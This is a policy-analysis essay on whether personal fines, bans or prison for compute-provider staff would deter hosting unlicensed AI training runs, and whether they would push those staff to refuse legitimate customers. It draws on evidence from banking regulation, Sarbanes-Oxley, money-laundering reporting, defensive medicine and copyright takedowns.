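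A company often can't penalize its employees enough to make them careful. A sacked employee finds another job, and one whom the company sues may have few assets or hide them. In one of the paper's examples, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he is careful, so care prevents $15,000 of expected harm and costs him only $2,000 in effort. The company pays him about $32,300 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. He chooses to be careless because he can then expect about $31,000, compared with about $30,000, after subtracting the cost of his effort, if he is careful.

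The employee becomes careful if the state can take another $100,000 from him after an accident. Polinsky and Shavell think it often can, because people who risk jail for not paying a fine will borrow from friends and relatives. He wants higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but the company's total costs still fall, from $50,000 to $38,000 per employee, because it pays for fewer accidents. In theory, then, companies should welcome fines on their own staff.

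Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for the company but a negligence rule for the employee. They see no benefit in fining the company more than the harm it caused, unless the company sometimes escapes detection.

Their model assumes that the company can pay. A small chip host could not pay for a disaster caused by an unlicensed model, so it would have too little reason to discipline careless staff. A personal penalty might give staff some of the missing incentive to be careful. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about pollution, see prison as a possible second-best option when a person's limited assets or a legal cap keeps fines too low.

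Threatening to destroy a company may not make its people more diligent. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage monitoring for misconduct inside it. Their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction. A cloud company is organised differently, but a licensing body that could only close a provider or do nothing might also discourage monitoring.

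The model also assumes that the company can see whether an accident happened but not how careful its employees are. A compute provider can observe some of that care directly. If the compliance officer's software records which customer files she has compared, her employer can pay her for comparing them without waiting to see whether an unlicensed run occurs. It is much harder to tell whether the chief executive thought seriously about the traffic-comparison tool before she turned it down, so the economic case for penalizing her personally is stronger.

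### What a million-dollar penalty is worth to the officer

Suppose that thorough checks would cost the compliance officer $20,000 a year in effort, including unpaid evenings, quarrels with sales and perhaps a smaller bonus. They would cut the chance of hosting an unlicensed run that year from 1% to 0.4%. If there is such a run, there is a 50% chance that a regulator detects it and fines her $1 million. The checks therefore reduce her expected fine by:

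0.006 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $3,000

That is far less than the checks cost her. The fine that would make them worthwhile is:

$20,000 ÷ (0.006 × 0.5) ≈ $6.7 million

Few compliance officers could pay that. The table shows what happens if the law or the employer changes something else. It assumes that a ten-year industry ban would cost her $150,000 a year in pay, and that she would give up $1 million to avoid each year in prison.

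| Penalty for the officer | What the checks are worth to her |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine, 50% detection | $3,000 |
| The same, but her employer repays 80% of the fine | $600 |
| $1 million fine, certain detection | $6,000 |
| $1 million fine, but only if she skipped the checks | $5,000 |
| $1 million fine and a ten-year ban | $7,500 |
| $1 million fine and six years in prison | $21,000 |
| $1 million fine and a ten-year ban, but only if she skipped the checks, with 90% detection | $22,500 |

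The fourth row shows why Polinsky and Shavell prefer a negligence rule for employees. Under strict liability, the officer can do every check and still be fined for the 0.4% of cases that the checks miss. Under a negligence rule, doing the checks protects her from any fine, so they are worth more to her even though the fine is the same. This works only if the regulator can tell whether she did them. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees who fear being wrongly found negligent may take too much care or avoid worthwhile business.

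Prison looks effective in the table because that row assumes a 50% chance of conviction, but courts rarely imprison people for carelessness. With a 5% chance of conviction, the same fine and sentence would make the checks worth only $2,100.

Real penalties for weak checks have been much smaller than $1 million. On the same assumptions, the $25,000 that Linda Busby paid FINRA would justify $75 of extra effort, and Michael LaFontaine's $450,000 would justify $1,350. The chance of a penalty may be smaller too. *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*, an article on Risk.net, counts 53 FCA investigations in the first six years of the Senior Managers Regime but only one enforcement action, against Jes Staley. If one in 53 detected runs led to a $1 million fine, that would justify about $57 of extra effort.

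This arithmetic leaves out a lot. Most people fear a ruinous loss more than its probability warrants, and many compliance officers do the job properly because they think it matters. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing types of check. Even the basic $1 million fine is enough to motivate any equally effective check if the officer values the effort it takes at less than $3,000. Looking up a customer in a licence register takes minutes, and comparing the owners named in three files might take an afternoon, but a fine gives her only a weak incentive to spend months on a difficult investigation.

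For those, it is easier to go through the company. The run in the shell-company example earns the provider $14 million in rent. At a 50% chance of detection, a company fine of $28 million would cancel the expected gain but give the company no reason to spend money on prevention. A fine of about $35 million would make $20,000 of checks worthwhile, even if all the rent were profit. A large cloud company could pay such a fine, but giving the officer an extra $20,000 for the work would be a cheaper way to avoid the risk.

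### Who ends up paying the fine

Indemnification can undo much of the effect of a personal fine, as the second row of the table shows. A fine would have to be about $33 million to justify the checks if the company repays 80% of it.

The law often lets companies reimburse the people a negligence rule is aimed at. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally lets a company reimburse an officer's fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. A compliance officer who honestly missed that shell companies had a common owner would probably meet that test, while a salesperson who helped set them up probably would not.

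Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect their managers, which spreads the cost of personal liability further. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and often exclude fines, but they commonly cover legal fees, which may exceed the fine.

Polinsky and Shavell would allow both insurance and indemnification, provided that the employee's liability and the company's add up to the whole harm. The company then loses money if protecting its staff from liability makes them careless, so it has a reason not to protect them too much. A provider that expects to pay much less than the whole harm does not have this reason.

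British financial regulators have a simpler rule, which bars firms from paying or insuring against an employee's regulatory fines. A training-licence law could copy it. Providers could still raise salaries in advance, but this would do little to weaken an officer's incentive to be careful. A careful officer in the example faces an expected fine of $2,000 a year. If her employer adds $2,000 to her salary, she keeps it whether or not there is an unlicensed run, so she still has $1 million to lose.

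A company can also offset an industry ban with a generous severance payment, so a legislature that wants bans to deter people would need to restrict those payments too.

### Bankers who married after the law changed

The best evidence that personal exposure changes behaviour comes from New England between 1867 and 1880. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers whose liability depended partly on when they had married. Under the older law, a husband generally gained control of his wife's property, so his creditors could reach much of it. New laws protected her property, so a banker who married after the change could have family wealth that was safe if his bank failed.

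Banks whose managers had married after a new law, and so had less personal liability, relied more on borrowed money, took longer to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where the manager's liability had fallen most, and bankers are unlikely to have timed their marriages in order to run riskier banks. Both points make it more likely that the reduced liability was the cause.

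These findings are based on measured behaviour, and the effect on fraudulent loans is particularly relevant to a licence that people will try to evade. But the bankers' exposure was much more certain than a compute manager's would be. A bank failure was public, and creditors did not need to prove that a manager had been careless, whereas an unlicensed run might never be discovered. In the earlier calculation, the nineteenth-century banker's chance of detection would be close to 100%, and he could lose much of what his family owned.

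The study is also better evidence about risk-taking than about effort, because a banker can avoid bad loans by lending less, without vetting borrowers more carefully.

### Executives who sign the accounts

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States to personally certify their companies' accounts. Someone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or 20 if the violation is wilful. The Commerce Department's proposed customer-identification rule for cloud companies would require a similar certification every year.

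Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied American companies from 1987 to 2005 and found that executives' behaviour only partly improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. To inflate reported profits, they relied less on accounting estimates, such as assuming that more customers would pay their debts, and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can harm the company but are much harder to prosecute.

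A head of infrastructure might respond to a certification rule in the same way. He would be less likely to falsify a customer's FLOP count, but more likely to look for a defensible counting method that keeps it low.

The act may also have made companies more cautious. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones, which the act mostly did not cover. The American companies cut back on research and investment and held more cash. Comparing countries helps rule out worldwide trends, but neither study can isolate the effect of the signature requirement. The act also changed auditing and boards of directors, and it followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which would have frightened executives anyway.

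### What managers report about themselves

The evidence on the Senior Managers Regime is more recent and closer to the rule a licensing body might adopt, but it is mostly opinion. The largest survey is in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA invited 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Some questions went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and others went to the department that ran it.

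Almost all the senior managers (94%) thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. A smaller share (83%) saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, and 14% saw no change. People often say a rule has improved others more than themselves, but 83% is still high.

These managers were answering a voluntary survey from their regulator, the PRA, about a regime they were in charge of, and the PRA itself urges some caution for that reason. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The sample's size matters less than who answered, since a random sample of 120 firms would be quite informative.

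Ordinary employees have less reason to praise the regime. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. According to the PRA, 58% agreed in 2016 and 66% in 2019. Some of this modest improvement may come from the survey covering a growing range of banks.

Between 2014 and 2018, firms also reported to the PRA nearly 400 serious incidents after which they cut somebody's bonus. But the figures did not show that the Senior Managers Regime had added anything to earlier rules on pay. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA only 16 times that they had disciplined senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, though senior managers held about 7,850 posts. The PRA called the number of notifications modest, and some firms may have avoided recording such cases.

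The industry's own research had much the same result. UK Finance, the banking trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, but found less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. A similar lack of change among other staff would be a problem at a compute provider, where the salesperson and the engineers are most likely to notice that three accounts belong to the same customer.

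*The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, by Hickman and Brener, draws on interviews with people who had implemented the regime or worked under it. Summarising that research, Hickman (2024) says the regime has instilled more responsibility in senior managers, but that debate continues about enforcement, culture and keeping talented staff. Hickman (2023) had earlier judged the regime, in *Reforming Bank Culture*, fit for purpose in principle but not yet in practice.

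Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives in 2018. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and, as a result, managed risks more actively and diligently. In an early account of the research, Sheedy reported that people who felt more accountable were not excessively stressed at work, and that stress was associated with a gap between a firm's advertised culture and its actual one.

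This is the most direct evidence on effort, and some of it comes from risk and compliance staff, who were in a good position to watch their executives. It is slightly surprising, because Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* notes that the regulator had taken no enforcement action under the regime by early 2021. So executives seem to have responded to something other than seeing colleagues punished. Clear responsibilities may have been enough, or the executives may have feared their own boards. The regime also required banks to defer part of executives' bonuses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of personal accountability from the effect of pay.

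Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime covered banks from 2016, insurers fully from 2018 and most other financial firms from 2019. A researcher could use this staggered start to compare complaints, losses or rule breaches at firms already covered with those at firms not yet covered. That could give better evidence than the PRA and UK Finance surveys, which collected opinions after the regime took effect.

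### Paper trails, silence and recruitment

Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some blamed unclear expectations about documentation. A manager who doesn't know which records would prove she took reasonable steps is likely to keep every record she can.

Some of that paperwork would be useful at a compute provider. A one-page note on why the head of infrastructure chose a particular counting method would make him think about the choice and help an investigator later, while twenty pages of legal advice on each customer would do neither. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), a review of psychological experiments, found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they must justify how they reached a decision, not just its outcome. People who must defend a decision they have already made tend to look for justifications instead.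 This is a reason to ask for a short explanation before a large customer gets its chips, rather than a full defence after something has gone wrong.

A more worrying effect is that personal liability can discourage people from sharing what they know, which may be the only way to detect an unlicensed run split across accounts. A manager who remembers the written warnings in the Haider and LaFontaine cases might prefer his engineers to raise suspicions aloud rather than in writing. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that enforcement that looks too rigid may produce a counterproductive culture.

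The measured evidence does not clearly support this fear. The New England bankers with more to lose admitted losses sooner than those with less. In the PRA's survey, 61% of firms reported a positive effect on the reporting of misconduct, and 47% on whistleblowing procedures. But better procedures don't necessarily make employees willing to use them. Firms also told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference, which gives employees a strong reason to keep their mistakes quiet.

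From the start, people predicted that personal accountability would make senior roles harder to fill. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described bankers in 2016 who avoided senior posts or played down their importance. A compute provider's head of infrastructure could do the same by giving up his formal title while continuing to run the machines. Research in *Held to account*, published by the hedge fund trade body AIMA, found that some future leaders would turn down senior roles because of the personal accountability.

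Four years into the regime, 83% of firms in the PRA's survey said that it had not made any senior post difficult to fill. A few struggled to recruit heads of operations and chief risk officers. Some also found it hard to attract people from information technology, though the PRA attributed this partly to general demand for their skills. The difficulty in hiring from IT is the most relevant to compute providers, which recruit from the same pool and would be applying personal accountability to people who have never worked under it.

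The PRA did not count how many compliance officers resigned or refused a job, so nobody can tell from its survey whether those who did were careless or unusually careful. A rule that drove away the careful ones could reduce diligence even if everyone who remained worked harder.

### Testing a provider with fake customers

Nobody has measured any of these effects at a compute provider. Even under a licensing law, counting unlicensed runs would be a poor way to measure diligence, because a regulator would see only the runs it caught. A provider with no known violations might have excellent staff who prevent them or very bad staff who miss them.

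Researchers have avoided this problem in another trade. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of requests to company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. The researchers also varied the wording of the emails at random to test whether particular information about the customer or the law changed the replies.

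A licensing body could test this by inventing three start-ups that share an owner and having each ask providers for 3,300 chips. It could send the same requests before and after a personal penalty came into force, and record who compared the files, who asked questions and who simply refused. It would also need to include some honest start-ups with equally thin paperwork, because otherwise a provider that refused every request would get a perfect score.

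Few providers can rent out thousands of chips at once, so the results would be rough, and sales teams would soon become suspicious of young companies with no products. Smaller orders would allow more tests. The licensing body could also plant signs of a link between existing test accounts and time how long each provider took to notice. If a run lasted 29 days, a provider that found the link on day 40 would have failed, even if its records were good.

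## Does personal exposure lead to refusing legitimate customers?

A compliance officer who fears a penalty can turn a doubtful customer away with one email instead of checking them more thoroughly. Whether she refuses too many customers depends on what she stands to lose and on how much harm an unlicensed training run would do.

### The officer's threshold and society's

Suppose that each approval is worth $2,000 to her, mostly through her bonus and better relations with the sales department. If she approves a customer who turns out to be training a model without a licence, she expects to lose $1 million. She does better by refusing when:

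chance of illegality × $1,000,000 > $2,000

She therefore refuses anyone she thinks is more than 0.2% likely to be breaking the law. Suppose also that a legitimate run is worth $10 million to society and an unlicensed one costs society $1 billion on average. Society would want her to refuse only above a much higher threshold:

$10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1%

She wrongly refuses every customer whose risk is between 0.2% and 1%. Refusing 100 customers who each have a 0.5% risk costs society about $1 billion in lost projects and prevents only $500 million of expected harm.

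If an unlicensed run costs $100 billion on average, society's threshold falls to 0.01%. The officer's own incentives don't change, so she now approves too many customers. Approving 100 customers with a risk of 0.1% each brings society about $1 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm.

The two thresholds match when an unlicensed run costs $5 billion. She refuses too many customers if the cost is lower and too few if it is higher. Nobody can estimate the actual cost with much confidence. If one unlicensed run in 1,000 caused a $1 trillion disaster and the rest were harmless, the average cost would be $1 billion. If one in ten did, it would be $100 billion. People may disagree about over-refusal because they estimate those odds differently.

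Her employer, the provider, earns $14 million in rent from the run in the shell-company example. If it were certain to be fined $140 million for hosting an unlicensed run, and all the rent were profit, it would refuse only customers with a risk above 10%. On the $1 billion estimate, society's threshold is lower than the company's but higher than the compliance officer's. A personal penalty could bring their joint decisions closer to society's threshold if she has to argue with the sales department, but it would make decisions too strict if she decided alone.

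The officer could also investigate before deciding. Suppose an investigation would take $5,000 worth of her effort and settle the question almost completely. For society, it would be worth spending $5,000 to rescue a $10 million project. But an approval is worth only $2,000 to her, so she refuses without investigating. A penalty for bad approvals is therefore most likely to cause refusals where checking is hardest.

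### Too many reports to be useful

An officer can also play it safe by reporting every customer to the government. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this behaviour for banks and money laundering. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transfer and gets a sometimes mistaken signal of whether it is suspicious. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether there is a report, since a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It investigates some transfers and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

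The bank will report even an unsuspicious transfer if:

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

If the fine is very low, the bank does not monitor. A moderate fine makes it monitor and report only the suspicious transfers, which is the best outcome for society. If the fine is too high, the bank reports everything, so the government learns nothing from the reports.

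An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, and monitoring and reporting each cost $100 per transfer. The government investigates 1% of unreported transfers. Any fine between about $1.2 million and $8.9 million then produces the best outcome, in which the bank reports 11% of transfers and about one in 12 of those is laundering. Above $8.9 million, the bank reports every transfer, and only one in 100 is laundering. If the government adjusts its investigations as the model assumes, the share of laundering it uncovers drops from 67% to 9%, which is no better than with no reports.

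American figures from the period fit the model. Fines rose steeply and banks filed far more suspicious-activity reports, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not they suspected anything. These are only national trends, though, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

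Better evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential records to study how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible, because an inspection with some follow-up is a much milder threat than the excessive fines in the model. In both cases, the pressure was on banks as firms, not on individuals.

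Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder and a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be fined. In the refusal calculation, greater harm justifies a larger penalty. Both can hold because Takáts models reports, and a needless report mainly wastes investigators' time, whereas a refusal prevents the run. A licensing law could reasonably punish hosting an unlicensed run severely and failing to file a report only moderately.

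Excessive reporting would probably be a smaller problem for compute providers than for banks. American banks and other firms were filing hundreds of thousands of reports a year by 2004, whereas a provider might have 200 customers who rent thousands of chips, few enough for a licensing body to read a file on each. But if the compliance officer reported every customer in the same words, officials would still have to work out which few were connected.

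### Banks that turned customers away

Banks have refused or dropped many customers they considered risky, a practice known as de-risking. The US legal definition, quoted in Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, includes failing to start a relationship as well as ending one.

Small banks in many countries depend on accounts at large foreign banks to make payments in dollars or euros, an arrangement called correspondent banking. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks. Three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in these relationships, as did roughly half of the authorities and slightly more than half of the smaller banks. IFC (2017), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, found a decline at 27% of banks worldwide and 35% in Sub-Saharan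 Africa. Its survey covered 300 banks in 92 countries, according to PYMNTS's *Correspondent Banking Declines Amid Regulatory Pressures, Says IMF*.

Nineteen of the 20 large banks in the World Bank survey cited concerns about money laundering or terrorist financing as a reason for cutting relationships, and 16 cited low profits. One respondent said banks were supposed to follow a risk-based approach but had "a fear based approach". Large banks also worried about being the last one left in a country, so some left merely because others had. After FinCEN publicly named one bank in a small financial centre as a money-laundering concern, other banks there lost many of their foreign relationships, even though they had no dealings with the named bank.

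Of the smaller banks affected, 92 found a replacement or some other arrangement, and ten could not. Some paid considerably more, and several dropped their own money-transfer customers to keep access. The survey did not establish how many of the lost customers were legitimate, so it is stronger evidence of caution than of excessive caution.

For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed a sample of 406 banks, including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border. The response rate was 46.5%. Between 2014 and 2016, an estimated 80% of border banks closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many of those closures were probably justified, since the most common reason was that the bank had filed suspicious-activity reports on the account.

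Eighty percent of border banks said they refused or limited accounts for risky types of business partly because such customers drew extra attention from regulators. One bank had stayed out of a promising border town because it thought a penalty for compliance failures there could shut down the whole bank.

Lawful businesses in this region can easily look suspicious. American produce distributors wire money to Mexican farmers, who may immediately withdraw it in cash to pay their workers. Money launderers move funds in much the same way. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after one to four suspicious-activity reports. Some bankers also said they had filed reports on customers they didn't suspect, to avoid criticism from examiners. If a bank does both, those reports can cause a customer to lose its account.

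GAO also examined branch closures. Counties that the government had designated as drug-trafficking areas were about 11 percentage points more likely than other counties to lose a branch the following year, after allowing for income, age and other factors. Calexico, a border town in California, lost five of its six branches in three years. But GAO warned that its model could not prove that regulation caused the closures, and six of the ten banks it asked said that compliance problems had not influenced their decisions.

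The US Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy that profitability was the main factor in de-risking. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, added that profitability depends partly on the cost of compliance. A bank may be able to check a money-transfer company properly but earn too little from the account to pay for the checks. The Treasury also saw de-risking as a threat to its own aims, because customers who lose their accounts may move their money outside the regulated system.

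In 2025 and 2026, American policy turned sharply against account closures, mainly those on political or reputational grounds. President Trump signed an executive order on fair access to banking in August 2025. In April 2026, two federal regulators adopted a rule that stops them from criticising a bank over "reputation risk", meaning bad publicity unrelated to its finances or operations. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) notes that the rule does not oblige banks to accept any particular business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to pursue discriminatory closures, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests this may exceed its authority.

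In October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published a review of the nine largest national banks it supervises, based on nearly 100,000 complaints and hundreds of individual decisions. The banks had restricted lawful industries such as coal, firearms and digital assets under vague policies, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026). These policies may have affected small businesses most, because the banks made exceptions for lucrative customers. The agency was carrying out the president's policy, and its review did not find that any bank had broken the law.

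In nearly all of this evidence, the banks feared penalties against the firm. Compliance officers could also face penalties, as Thomas Haider did, but none of the surveys measures fear of personal penalties separately.

### Doctors and websites

Medicine offers better evidence on personal liability, because American patients can sue doctors by name. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 in states that had limited malpractice liability and states that had not. Direct limits, such as caps on damages, reduced spending on these patients by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors under greater legal pressure had apparently ordered treatment that did their patients little good.

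Insurers pay most malpractice damages, so the doctors were probably reacting to the time, stress and loss of reputation that a lawsuit brings. A compliance officer may therefore keep much of her fear even if her employer repays her fine. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office applied similar methods to a wider range of illnesses and found no saving, but it later accepted a small one.

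Extra treatment is more like a needless customer check than a refusal. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) also asked about refusals in a survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists, when malpractice insurance was expensive and hard to get. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients who had complicated problems or seemed likely to sue. Avoiding such patients is the closest parallel to a compliance officer avoiding customers with complicated ownership. The doctors were describing their own behaviour and had an interest in weaker liability, so the true figure may be lower.

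Under American copyright law, a website can avoid paying damages for material its users post if it promptly removes the material after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. The website loses little by removing a lawful video, but could owe up to $150,000 for a single work if it leaves an unlawful one up. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on interviews with online services and a random sample of more than 1,800 removal requests from a set of over 108 million. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed. More than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity.

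Some services told the researchers that they removed material despite such doubts because they feared liability. The percentages describe faulty requests and do not show how often a service removed something lawful. The liability here falls on the company that runs the service, so the company can remove too much even if its employees do not fear a personal penalty.

### Which customers would look risky to a compute provider?

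Besides start-ups that resemble shell companies, a cautious compliance officer would worry about foreign companies whose owners she cannot look up in a reliable register. She might also worry about a university, because dozens of research groups may share one account and the university may not know what each group is training.

Resellers, which rent computing in bulk and pass it on to their own customers, are probably the most likely to be refused, because the provider may not know who the final user is. Large banks had the same problem with their correspondents. Thirteen of the 20 in the World Bank survey said that the difficulty or cost of checking a correspondent's own customers had led them to cut relationships. They did not think the law required those checks, but they were unsure what their supervisors expected and erred on the side of caution.

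The 2024 US proposal on customer identification could have caused similar uncertainty. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin pointed out that a cloud company would have had to refuse an account if it could not verify the customer or its owners. It would also have had to drop a foreign reseller if keeping it "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use. Any reseller increases that risk slightly, so a nervous provider could have read the rule as a reason to drop all its foreign resellers. The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary restrict access for an entire country, even though many or most of the users there might be legitimate.

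Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected the reporting rules to affect only a handful of foreign AI developers at first. They were more concerned about verification, since a cloud company would probably have to rely on the customer's own account of its safety tests and past security breaches. A group of French experts had warned that the American plans could slow AI development in other countries. Allison and Triolo also report that an earlier version of the customer checks stalled amid pushback from cloud companies. The Commerce Department, however, believed that many providers already collected the information it wanted.

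Profit will probably make compute providers more reluctant than banks to refuse large customers. Each shell company in the example pays about $4.7 million in rent, which the sales department will fight to keep. A university group that wants 50 chips for a month pays about $73,000 at the same price, which may not cover the cost of a long investigation. Like the banks in the October 2026 review, a provider may therefore be strict with small customers and flexible with lucrative ones. That would focus scrutiny on the wrong customers, because 50 chips would take about 16 years to reach the licensing threshold.

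A personal penalty would partly correct this, since the officer's loss would be the same however much rent the customer pays. She would probably become stricter with large customers, who pose most of the danger, but she has no reason to be more lenient with small ones unless the law lets her ignore them. The simplest way to protect most universities and start-ups is therefore to set a minimum size below which the provider has no duty to check for unlicensed training, provided that it still looks for small accounts that work together.

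A refused customer may also struggle to find another host, because few companies can supply thousands of chips at short notice. Gilbert + Tobin noted that the 2024 proposal let cloud companies share information about threats, possibly including lists of high-risk foreign customers. Sharing would help catch a developer who splits a run across providers, but one officer's unfounded suspicion could then lead every large host to refuse an honest start-up.

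### Changing the officer's choice

The table shows how various rules would change the officer's refusal threshold. Each later row changes one thing from the first, and the amounts are again illustrative.

| Rule | She refuses above |
|---|---|
| Approval worth $2,000, expected loss of $1 million | 0.2% |
| A ten-year industry ban, worth $1.5 million to her, on top of the fine | 0.08% |
| Written reasons for each refusal, costing her $500 of effort | 0.25% |
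| An appeal that costs her an average of $3,000 in time and lost bonus per refusal | 0.5% |
| No penalty if she did the required checks, with the regulator wrongly penalising her in one case in ten | 2% |

A licence register would change her estimate of the risk, but not her threshold. If a start-up looks 0.5% likely to be running an unlicensed job and the register confirms its licence for that job, the risk might fall to 0.05%, and she would approve it. Honest customers whose runs are too small to need a licence would have no entry, but the licensing body could let them register their projects voluntarily. The shell companies could register too, but they would have to give false details directly to the government, which could compare all three applications.

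Giving refused customers written reasons would help them, though it would have a small effect on the compliance officer's incentives. The World Bank urged large banks to tell smaller banks why they were ending a relationship, so that the smaller banks could fix the problem. Similarly, a start-up told that the provider could not confirm who its largest shareholder is can send better documents. An explanation could also teach a dishonest developer what to hide. To reduce that risk, the provider could name the missing document without revealing that it had noticed traffic between accounts.

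Appeals work only if customers use them. Copyright law lets users contest a removal, but Urban and colleagues found that users rarely did. A developer with a $10 million project has much more reason to appeal than someone who has lost a video. The appeal would have to be quick, since a start-up that waits six months for chips may run out of money. An independent reviewer could decide within a week, and the provider could keep the chips available until then.

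Protection for good-faith approvals has the largest effect in the table. American law already shields banks and their employees from lawsuits over suspicious-activity reports, so it protects an employee who reports a customer more clearly than one who decides the customer is honest. A training-licence law could protect both, provided the officer completed a defined set of checks and recorded why she approved the customer. Takáts suggested a similar protection for banks, in which those with a good reporting record would be free of fines for a period.

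However, the checks must be fairly quick. If they take $1,500 worth of her effort, an approval is worth only $500 to her, and her threshold falls from 2% to 0.5%. The checks must also catch some offenders, because otherwise the protection lets her approve anyone with complete paperwork.

A provider could also limit a new customer instead of refusing it, as the World Bank suggested for correspondent banks. If each of the three shell companies got only 500 chips for the first 29 days, their joint run would reach 15% of the licensing threshold in that time, and the head of infrastructure would have a month of traffic records to examine. An honest start-up would lose some time but keep its project. The World Bank also suggested giving at least three months' notice before ending a relationship, which would be dangerous here because the original run could finish three times in that period.

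All these remedies except the register and the trial period make the officer more willing to approve, which is a mistake if unlicensed runs are extremely harmful. The law could match society's 1% threshold in the first calculation by reducing her expected loss to $200,000. Matching the 0.01% threshold that follows from $100 billion of harm would mean raising it to $20 million, which hardly any compliance officer could pay. A legislature that believed the $100 billion estimate would do better to require the licensing body's clearance before any customer gets thousands of chips. The body's officials could also be overcautious, since the public would blame them more readily for a disaster than for a start-up that never got its chips.

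## Which person should answer, and for how serious a failure?

A law that punished a person for hosting an unlicensed training run would have to specify which person, and how badly that person must have behaved. The two choices are connected. Punishing a chief executive without proof of fault is harsh, but punishing a compliance officer that way is harsher, because the executive could have stopped the run, while the officer may only have been able to object in writing.

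### Who can stop a customer?

Liability could fall on whoever has the power to turn a customer away or cut it off. By that test, the chief compliance officer (CCO) is often the wrong target. The New York City Bar Association, in its *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2021), points out that she is responsible for her firm's compliance with the law, which depends on "other human beings whom the CCO cannot control". Her department earns no revenue and has no guaranteed budget, and the ordinary whistleblower laws don't protect her if she only complains internally.

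Surveys of American compliance staff give this some support. The National Society of Compliance Professionals' *Firm and CCO Liability Framework* (2023) reports that 70% thought their firm's compliance function lacked resources, and 20% said they had too little authority to develop and enforce policies. The society represents compliance officers, so it has an interest in the subject. Its figures also suggest that most compliance officers have enough authority.

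FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, has partly accepted the argument. In March 2022 it told firms that it would charge a compliance officer under its general supervision rule only if the firm had given her supervisory duties and she had not carried them out reasonably.

At a compute provider, the head of infrastructure has the most direct power, since he can end a run within minutes. The executive in charge of sales can refuse a contract and also sets the commissions that tempt a salesperson to sign a doubtful customer. Tehrani (2017) argues in *Haider Settlement* that such business managers should be the first to answer. She relies on a widely used model in which managers who run a business control its risks, compliance staff monitor them, and auditors check both groups.

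The chief executive can overrule all of these people and decides how much to spend on checks. But how much she knows about individual customers depends on the size of the company. If three customers rented 10,000 chips between them, she would probably know about them at a small host, where they would be among the biggest accounts, but she might never hear of them at Amazon or Microsoft.

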